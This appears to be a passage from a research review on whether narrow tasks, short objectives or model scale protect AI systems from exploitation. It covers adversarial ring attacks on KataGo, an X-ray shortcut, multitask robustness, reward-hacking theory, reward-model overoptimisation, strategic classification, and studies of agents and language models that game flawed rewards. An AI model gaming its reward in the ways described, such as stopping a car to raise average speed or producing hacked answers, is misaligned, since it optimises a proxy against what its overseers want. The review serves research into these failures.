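Look-ahead made KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won most games. The adversary won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined 10 million positions, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

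Since the adversary loses to amateurs, it can't be winning through general skill at Go. It exploits a particular weakness that other programs share. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player this weak would normally have no chance against either program. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then used the strategy by hand, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically unbeatable. Other people have since used the ring attack against several leading programs. Timbers and colleagues separately trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows, and won 65% of games when it examined 800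 positions per move.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against a later network, even though that network examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as before, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 positions per move.

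Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
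| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This happens even though KataGo had trained under that rule and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

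For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary, and it kept its resistance to the earlier ones. But the next adversary found a ring with a different size, location or interior. To people, these rings look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo evidently learned to handle the rings it had faced without learning what they had in common. More rounds might help, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

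The third defence tested a suggestion by KataGo's developer that the weakness came from its convolutional network. Such a network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, so KataGo may have learned a local method of judging whether stones are safe that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary, which had never played against this program, still won 2.5% of games, and a version trained against the program won 78%. Convolutional networks are therefore not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, but they did not train a comparable program without it.

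These defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, so training on a large enough variety of attacks might still work.

### What the Go results rule out

A system can have a narrow task, a short and correct objective and a very large set of self-play games and still lose to an opponent trained to beat it. KataGo had all three, and it lost to several different attacks.

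KataGo is still far stronger than human professionals in ordinary play. The experiments did not test whether a smaller network would be easier or harder to exploit. They also provide no evidence about specification gaming, since KataGo's objective was correct.

They also don't show that narrow systems are easier to break than broad ones. Go's limited set of legal moves may well rule out attacks that would work on a system with more varied inputs. Wang and colleagues warn that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

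### An X-ray network that recognised the hospital

Detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays is another narrow task with a short objective, which is to match the diagnosis in the radiologist's report. X-rays differ between hospitals, though nobody is trying to fool the network. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained their networks to predict nine diagnoses but evaluated only pneumonia.

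They measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together scored 0.931 on new images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The first figure overstated how well the network worked even at the two hospitals that supplied its training data. The network scored 0.805 on new images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on new images from the NIH alone. The score rose when the researchers mixed the two because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. About nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the mixture came from Mount Sinai, so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image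 scored 0.861.

To use this shortcut, a network has to tell where an image comes from. A network trained to name the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the NIH. Another network told images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards apart without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, so a network can learn such a shortcut even within one hospital.

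Zech and colleagues then tested the effect of the shortcut directly. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the division of those cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Patients with pneumonia: Mount Sinai, NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
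| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1%, 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1%, 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The task, objective, network design and number of patients were the same in every row, so none of them can explain the differences. When a patient's hospital did not predict the disease, the network did equally well on images from familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network scored on images from the same sources, with no corresponding gain in Indiana.

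It is less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the scores of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. In the original comparison, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on either one alone, although these differences are also uncertain. The clearest danger is that a hospital would trust the score of 0.931 and expect the same accuracy on its own images.

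### Training one network on several tasks

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether narrowness itself affects robustness by varying the number of tasks that networks perform on photographs. A network might label the object at each pixel, estimate the distance to each point, and trace the edges of objects. The tasks share one large part of the network, the encoder, and each has a smaller part of its own.

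Mao and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect several tasks to help. For each task, the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the image increases the task's error fastest, and its length shows how fast. An attacker who wants to spoil all the tasks at once has to follow the average of their gradients. If those point in different directions, they partly cancel out. When all M tasks have gradients of the same typical length, and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the network's vulnerability is proportional to

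√((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M)

For unrelated tasks, ρ is 0 and the expression becomes 1/√M, so four tasks are half as vulnerable as one. If ρ is 0.5, four tasks are 79% as vulnerable as one, and adding more tasks can't bring this below 71%. If ρ is 1, extra tasks make no difference.

The formula covers only attacks on all the tasks together. It doesn't show that a single task, such as object labelling, becomes harder to attack once a network also estimates distance. To test the effect on single tasks, Mao and colleagues trained 110 networks on indoor photographs, each with one of 11 main tasks and one additional task, and attacked only the main task. In 90 of the 110 pairs, the network did better under attack than one trained on the main task alone. The average improvement over all 110 pairs was about 10%.

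The improvement was small compared with the damage from the attacks. In a related experiment with street scenes, a network that only labelled objects scored about 49 out of 100 on ordinary images and about 10 under a strong attack. Adding tasks raised the score under attack by roughly one point.

### Why a larger study found no reliable benefit

*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with 935 combinations of tasks, using the same collection of indoor photographs. It found that adding tasks did not reliably make networks more robust, and sometimes made them less so. The table compares these experiments with the 110 pairs.

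| | Mao and colleagues | Ghamizi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | One design and size | The same one, plus larger and different ones |
| Weight of the additional task in training | 0.1 or 0.01 of the main task's | Equal, then adjusted for each combination |
| Largest change to any pixel | 4 of 255 brightness levels | Usually 8, with tests from 4 to 32 |
| Attacks | Standard gradient attack | The same kind, plus two that adapt as they proceed |

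With equal weights, an additional task counts as much in training as the main one. Under this weighting, every additional task that Ghamizi and colleagues report made object labelling more vulnerable. Attacks raised its error by 82% when the network had no other task, and by 86% to 97% when it had one. When they used weights that other researchers had chosen to improve ordinary accuracy, the increase was only 52% to 58%, which looks like strong support for training on several tasks.

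That benefit disappeared under attacks that adjust their steps as they go. The error on object labelling then rose by about 90% with or without a second task, whatever the weights. Ghamizi and colleagues think that changing the weights made the gradients less useful to the standard attack without removing the weakness. The same may be true of some of the improvement that Mao and colleagues found, since they also chose the weights task by task. But this is a guess, because they used different weights and did not test these adaptive attacks.

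The strength of the attack also matters. Ghamizi and colleagues found no reliable protection once the attacker could change pixels by more than 4 levels, which was the limit in the 110 pairs. Their results agreed with the earlier ones when they limited the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. The type of limit can't fully explain the disagreement, though, because Mao and colleagues also limited the change to each pixel.

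The formula also assumes that every task has gradients of about the same length. Suppose one task's gradient has length 1, another's has length 3, and the two point in unrelated directions. Their average has length √(1² + 3²)/2, or about 1.6, so an attack on both tasks does more damage than an attack on the first alone. Ghamizi and colleagues make a similar point with an upper bound that depends on the new task's gradient and the largest existing one, but not on the number of tasks. In their experiments, vulnerability jumped mainly when they added object labelling to the tasks under attack. A network's robustness may therefore depend more on which tasks it learns than on how many. Language-model classifiers likewise differed in robustness between equally narrow tasks.

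Whether adding a second task makes the first more vulnerable can depend on the attack, even for the same pair of tasks. When Ghamizi and colleagues added object labelling to a network that finds edges where one object hides another, edge detection became more vulnerable to one of two adaptive attacks and less vulnerable to the other.

Using a larger network did not make adding tasks a better way to increase robustness to attack. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task networks that used the two larger versions of the original encoder were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts.

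Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, varied how much of the network the tasks share and found that networks with more sharing were more vulnerable, because a change to the image that spoils one task is more likely to spoil the others. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks* (2023), reports that when sharing increased, attacks on object labelling carried over to other tasks 23 times as strongly, and attacks on distance estimation about twice as strongly. More sharing normally means fewer parameters in total, so this comparison doesn't completely separate the effects of task structure and model size.

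In all of these studies, the networks with more tasks saw the same kinds of photographs as those with one. The experiments therefore tested only one part of task breadth, the number of outputs a network produces, and not the effect of handling more kinds of situation. They suggest that training against attacks (adversarial training) matters more than adding tasks. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, attacks worsened performance by 47% to 106% in networks with ordinary training, and by 6% to 29% after adversarial training.

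## Is a short objective harder to game?

An objective's length is a poor guide to how easy it is to game. Whether the objective matches the designer's wishes across everything the system might do matters more, and both short and long objectives can fail to match them. Some objectives are learned models, and their size and training data affect how much optimisation they can withstand. When people game a published rule, the result also depends on how hard it is for them to change the facts that the rule uses.

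### Short can be right and long can be wrong

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the example of a household robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Suppose the owner cares equally about the rooms, so each clean room is worth one point to her. She could give the robot any of these objectives:

| Objective | Points for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Length | Does it match her wishes? |
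|---|---|---|---|
| One point per clean room | 1, 1, 1 | Short | Yes |
| One point for a clean attic | 1, 0, 0 | Short | No: the attic alone beats the other two rooms together |
| A separate value for each room | 1, 1.5, 3 | Longer | No: the kitchen alone beats the other two rooms together |

If an owner did value the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3 points, the longer objective would be correct for her, and one point per clean room would wrongly rank the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen. The reward for the Lego arm that flipped a brick was also long and wrong, because one of its several terms measured the wrong point on the brick.

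### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse and colleagues define a safe proxy by comparing policies in pairs. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true objective, and J₂(π) its total under the proxy. The two objectives are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is unhackable if there is no pair of policies, π and π′, for which switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score but makes the true result worse.

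Leaving a room out of the cleaning objective can be safe. Suppose the owner values three clean rooms equally, but the robot gets a point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either always cleans a room or never does, it can raise its score only by cleaning more of the rewarded rooms. Even if it also stops cleaning the kitchen, the owner is no worse off. If the bedroom's point is also removed, the objective becomes hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one.

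Even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen fails if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the robot can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does. The only exception is when one of the two objectives gives every policy the same score, so it can't be used to choose between them.

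The proof relies on the fact that a policy's score is linear in its visit counts, which record how often it can expect to take each action in each state:

F(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)]

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later visits count for less, the first sum runs over time steps t, and R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s. If a policy cleans the kitchen 0.5 times on average, and each cleaning earns 3 points, the kitchen adds 1.5 to its score.

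Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Scores are linear in these counts, so the points with equal scores under one objective form a flat surface, or a straight line if there are only two coordinates. With two coordinates, the true objective and the proxy each have such a line through any given policy. If the lines cross, they divide the area around that policy into four wedges, and in one of them the proxy score is higher and the true score lower. When random policies are allowed, small changes in every direction are possible, so some policy lies in that wedge and the proxy is hackable.

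An unhackable proxy must therefore have the same lines as the true objective, and its score must rise in the same direction. If it rose in the opposite direction, every improvement on the proxy would be a loss on the true objective. Linearity makes the lines parallel everywhere, so if the two objectives agree around one policy, they agree around all of them.

The proof does not depend on the length of the objective. A reward of any length is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies and unhackable if it ranks them all correctly. The theorem also gives reason to doubt that a narrow task makes an objective safe. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward for one narrow task, however well it describes that task, will almost inevitably be hackable if one treats it as a proxy for everything people value.

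### Restricting what the system can do

The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both restrictions still allow small changes in every direction.

With a finite set of policies, however, such as all those that involve no randomness, every true objective has an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it and doesn't score all policies equally, provided at least two of the policies have different visit counts. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually until two policies that used to differ in score are tied. The new reward then no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it hasn't yet reversed the order of any pair. This is why the robot could safely ignore the kitchen when it had only eight possible policies.

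Skalse and colleagues define a simplification as a reward that removes distinctions between policies without adding any, and a proxy of this kind does not always qualify. They examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. For one ranking of the four, a reward can tie the two worst policies and keep the rest of the order, but no reward can tie the middle two without tying all four.

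The definition is very strict. If the owner's proxy gave 1.01 points for the kitchen instead of 1, it would be hackable, but no improvement in the proxy score could lose her more than a hundredth of a room. A robot that maximised this proxy would still clean all three rooms, as she wants. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore differences below some threshold, or consider how likely training is to encounter a harmful pair. The theorem shows that almost every proxy could lead some search to a worse result, but not how often real training goes wrong or how much harm results.

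### Objectives that are learned models

Length doesn't describe a reward model very well. The instruction behind it may be short, such as "predict which answer a person would prefer", but the function that produces the scores can have billions of parameters. The reward model's size and training data are more useful to consider.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a language model can optimise a learned reward before the true result gets worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer, then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

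They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning. To measure how far each moved the policy, they used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward R follows

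best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how strongly further optimisation undoes them. With best-of-n sampling, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point the proxy score would keep rising while the answers got worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

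Individual answers are less regular than the averages. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of ten was the correct one, a sponge. The top answer out of a hundred was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge answer but a much lower gold score.

Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra proxy point would bring half a point of gold reward on average. The gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding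 length after answers have become far too long. The weakness would then be in the objective itself, because its training data didn't cover such answers.

### The objective's size and data, and the policy's size

Gao and colleagues varied the sizes of the two models and the amount of reward-model data separately.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect on the gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model: 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Policy of 1.2 billion parameters; 90,000 comparisons | Larger reward models gave better results and a smaller β |
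| Number of comparisons used to train the reward model | Reward model of 12 million parameters | More data gave better results and less over-optimisation |
| Policy: 1.2 or 6 billion parameters | Reward model of 12 million parameters | The larger policy started higher and gained less, but peaked at almost the same distance |

The gap between proxy and gold scores, which measures how far a policy exploits the proxy, was also nearly the same for both policy sizes. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and other researchers have compared agents of different sizes on flawed handwritten rewards. But "a larger model" is ambiguous here, because enlarging the reward model made the objective harder to exploit, while enlarging the policy had little effect on how much it exploited the objective.

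With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. To test whether the models just needed more training steps, the researchers went through 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once. This left the gold reward unchanged, whereas going through 8,000 different comparisons once raised it substantially.

They could not find an equally clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward achievable with each proxy grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. On such a curve, half of the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000.

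Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit in an idealised model where the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The average gain can be at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are suitable for a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this limit, but collecting more comparisons can.

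Aouad and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of comparisons. They kept 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Each proxy also went through its data once, so larger sets meant more training steps. Gao and colleagues' repetition test makes it unlikely that the extra steps explain the whole improvement, but the greater variety of prompts might explain much of it.

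Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Smaller policies, and policies kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation.

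All of these experiments use a gold model as the standard of truth, so they can't detect cases where that model differs from what people want. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than the curves show.

### Eight reward models compared

More recently, *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight publicly available reward models on 1,203 pairs of answers. Each pair contains a good answer and a flawed one designed to look just as good, for example by citing false authority, removing necessary caveats or answering a slightly different question. For the legal and policy questions, about two-thirds of the benchmark, the two answers are also about the same length. The table shows how often each model scored the good answer higher on the 967 pairs reserved for testing, where guessing would give 50%.

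| Reward model | Parameters | Good answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% |
| InternLM2-reward | 1.8 billion | 70.0% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8 billion | 71.8% |
| InternLM2-reward | 20 billion | 79.9% |

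Liu and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't solve the problem, and the table supports them. The two models with 8 billion parameters differ by 12 points, while the small and large InternLM2 models differ by 10. Models from different families also differ in design and training data, so the InternLM2 pair is the closest to a test of size. The larger InternLM2 model did better overall but was more easily fooled by false or unsupported authority, choosing the good answer 83.8% of the time compared with 89.9% for the smaller one.

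By the researchers' own figures, the 20-billion-parameter model does better than each of two of the smaller Skywork models on six of the 13 kinds of flaw, worse on five and equally well on two. They overstate the result when they write that it does worse than those two models on most kinds. Its lower average comes largely from answers to the wrong question.

Liu and colleagues also edited the last layer of each reward model to make it less sensitive to features that had led it to prefer flawed answers. The edit left the number of parameters unchanged but raised the rate by an average of 21 points on the kinds of flaw it targeted. The improvement depended on having examples of those flaws. They did not train a policy against any of the reward models, so their benchmark measures whether the models can recognise prepared flaws, not how robust they are when a policy searches for new ones.

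### People who game a published rule

People respond to objectives too. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, parents who knew this could fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

The researchers describe the situation as a game in which the school publishes a rule and each applicant can then pay to change their features before the school applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant will pay anything less than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The school wants its decisions to be right about the applicants as they were before any changes.

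Suppose adding a shelf of books takes 0.25 units of effort and gaining an extra exam mark takes 1. Ana has 4 shelves and 7 marks and would do well at the school. Ben has 2 shelves and 3 marks and would not. The table shows how much effort each would need under four possible rules.

| Published rule | Ana's cost | Ben's cost | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 7 shelves | 0.75 | 1.25 | Both |
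| At least 7 marks | 0 | 4 | Ana |
| Shelves plus marks at least 10 | 0 | 1.25 | Both |
| A quarter of shelves plus marks at least 9 | 1 | 5.5 | Ana |

A rule that uses only shelves is as short as one that uses only marks, but Ben can game only the shelf rule. Combining the two features works when the school weights each by how hard it is to change, but not when a shelf that is easy to add counts as much as a mark that is hard to gain. The school also sets the threshold at 9 to allow for gaming, since anyone who originally scored more than 7 will find it worthwhile to make up the difference.

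Hardt and colleagues prove that a threshold of this kind is the best possible rule when costs are "separable". In the simplest case, each set of features has its own cost, and an applicant who changes from one set to another bears only the increase. For any more complicated rule, some threshold rule accepts exactly the same applicants after they respond. The school therefore loses nothing by publishing a short rule, even if the pattern it wants to predict is very complicated. If applicants can choose the least costly of several such ways to change their features, the school may need a separate threshold for each, so the length of the best rule depends on the costs. For general costs, even finding a near-optimal rule can be computationally intractable.

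*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they imply that, for any two sets of features, moving from one to the other is free in at least one direction. For example, Ben could give up exam marks and use the savings to buy books. In the table, the same applicants get in whether or not such trades are possible, but that won't always be true. The school also may not know the costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies how it could improve its rule over several rounds by observing how people respond.

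Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the method was partly wrong about how hard gaming was for them.

How easy a rule is to game depends on whether it is public as well as how long it is. If a long secret rule is harder to game than a short published one, the reason could be its length, its secrecy or both. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions. In some areas, regulations also require decision-makers to disclose their rules.

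Whether people game a rule also depends on the stakes. If a place at the school were worth 6 to Ben instead of 2, he would spend the 5.5 needed to pass the weighted rule, even though its wording had not changed. The school could raise the threshold again, but Ana, who is already qualified, would then have to spend more to pass. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) examines this burden on qualified people and warns that a rule can be less fair when some groups can game it more easily than others. The burden may be easier to justify if the rule encourages people to improve. Hardt and colleagues' model treats an hour of study and a shelf of unread books alike, as things Ben spends to pass the rule, but only the study might make him a better student.

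## Do larger models game a flawed objective more?

Controlled studies have found opposite results. In simulations of traffic and other control problems, larger networks often earned more of a flawed reward while doing worse on the true objective. When language models learned to answer questions about pictures, larger ones gamed their rewards less. Both results make sense if larger models are mainly better at earning reward. They would then game more when exploiting a flaw earns the most reward, and less when doing the task properly earns just as much. Training also matters, because models of the same size can differ greatly in how often they game.

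### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained reinforcement-learning agents in four simulated environments. The agents drove cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 outbreak, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flew a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. The researchers wrote a true reward for each environment and trained agents on a total of nine flawed versions of these rewards. They also made the networks wider and deeper, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

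As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

| Flaw in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different quantities from the true reward | Average speed instead of commute time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
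| Right quantity, measured in too few places | Speed near a merge only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four proxies with the wrong weights did no harm at any size tested. Nine proxies are too few to establish a pattern, but the results show that a larger network doesn't make every flawed proxy harmful.

Some of the losses also depend on which objective is treated as the true one. In the COVID simulation, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. They lost true reward because it included a political penalty for acting before the public could see any danger, and the proxy left that penalty out. In the diabetes simulation, larger policies did more to prevent dangerously low blood sugar, which their proxy rewarded. Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be the cost of treatment to a poorer patient. At $0.32 per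 unit, the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each.

### How stopping a car raises the average speed

In the clearest case of gaming, cars have to merge from a ramp into highway traffic. The agent controls the self-driving cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The designer wants short commutes without much acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the vehicles.

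A small policy merges its car, which slows the highway traffic slightly. A large policy stops the car on the ramp so that nobody on the highway has to slow down. Stopping the car can improve the proxy and make the true result worse, as in the following invented figures for 19 highway cars and one car on the ramp, each with 2 kilometres to travel.

| | Car merges | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each highway car | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
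| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 20 m/s | 23.75 m/s |
| Time for each highway car | 100 s | 80 s |
| Time for the ramp car | 100 s | At least 1,000 s |
| Average commute | 100 s | At least 126 s |

A stopped car's delay can grow without limit, but the car can't lower the average speed by much, because it is only one of 20 and its speed can't go below zero.

Stopping a car seems to require only a simple rule. Pan and colleagues' trustworthy reference policy for this task had a single hidden layer of four units, and even a network that small could probably have learned to brake and remain stopped. Larger networks may have stopped the car because training led them to that behaviour more readily, rather than because small networks had too few parameters to learn it.

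The merging task with average speed as the proxy was also the only case in which runs with more proxy reward tended to have less true reward. Pan and colleagues checked this by running each trained policy 30 times. In most other cases, runs with more proxy reward also had more true reward, yet gaming still occurred.

In *Riverraid*, by contrast, larger networks trained on one of the flawed rewards did better on the true reward, which was the game's score. The flawed reward encouraged staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks shot less but flew more skilfully, so they survived longer and earned points for passing checkpoints. A few agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them survive without playing.

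### Is a larger network simply a more capable one?

Pan and colleagues treat size as one way of making an agent more capable, and they tested three others. However, they varied each of these in only one environment:

- They varied the number of training steps in *Riverraid*, using a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward rose at first and then fell as training continued.
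- In traffic, they varied how precisely the agent could control a car's acceleration. More precise control lowered the true reward.
- In the COVID simulation, they varied how many people took random tests, which gave the agent better information about the outbreak. More testing lowered the true reward slightly.

In *Riverraid*, making the network larger did not lower the true reward under either proxy, so longer training and a larger network had different effects. In the other two environments, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. Calling this gaming is a stretch because the agent gained little or nothing on the stated objective. These results give some reason to worry about more capable agents in general, but they don't show that the four changes are interchangeable.

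### Larger models that gamed less

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied Qwen3-VL, a language model that takes both images and text as input. They trained versions with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse dangerous ones. Each version learned first from example responses and then through reinforcement learning with an automatic reward.

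The simplest reward, called "outcome-only", checks whether the model refused and whether it should have. For a dangerous question it gives 3 points for refusing and −3 for answering. For a harmless one it gives 1.5 points for answering and −1.5 for refusing. Small adjustments discourage long or repetitive responses, but nothing checks whether an answer is correct.

The "answer-aware" reward also compares the response with a reference answer. A response that contains a share *c* of the reference's words earns 3√*c* points, so a quarter of the words earns half of the maximum 3 points. A longer version adds a keyword check on what the response mentions from the picture.

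After training, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether each response was reward hacking. The table shows the share it judged to be reward hacking when all the questions were clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Answer-aware with keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
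| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The rate fell as the models got larger under all three rewards. Under the outcome-only reward, most of the fall came before 8 billion parameters, and the two largest models differed by about three of the 320 test responses. Improving the reward could also lower the rate more than enlarging the model did. The 4-billion-parameter model with the answer-aware reward had a lower rate than the 32-billion-parameter model with the outcome-only reward.

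A low hacking rate did not mean that reinforcement learning had improved the model. The judge also compared each response with the same model's response before reinforcement learning, scoring both from 0 to 10. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 54.9% of responses got worse with the outcome-only reward and 26.4% got worse with the answer-aware reward. The average score still rose at every size under the answer-aware reward, by 0.21, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.22 points from the smallest model to the largest, so the improvement didn't grow steadily with size.

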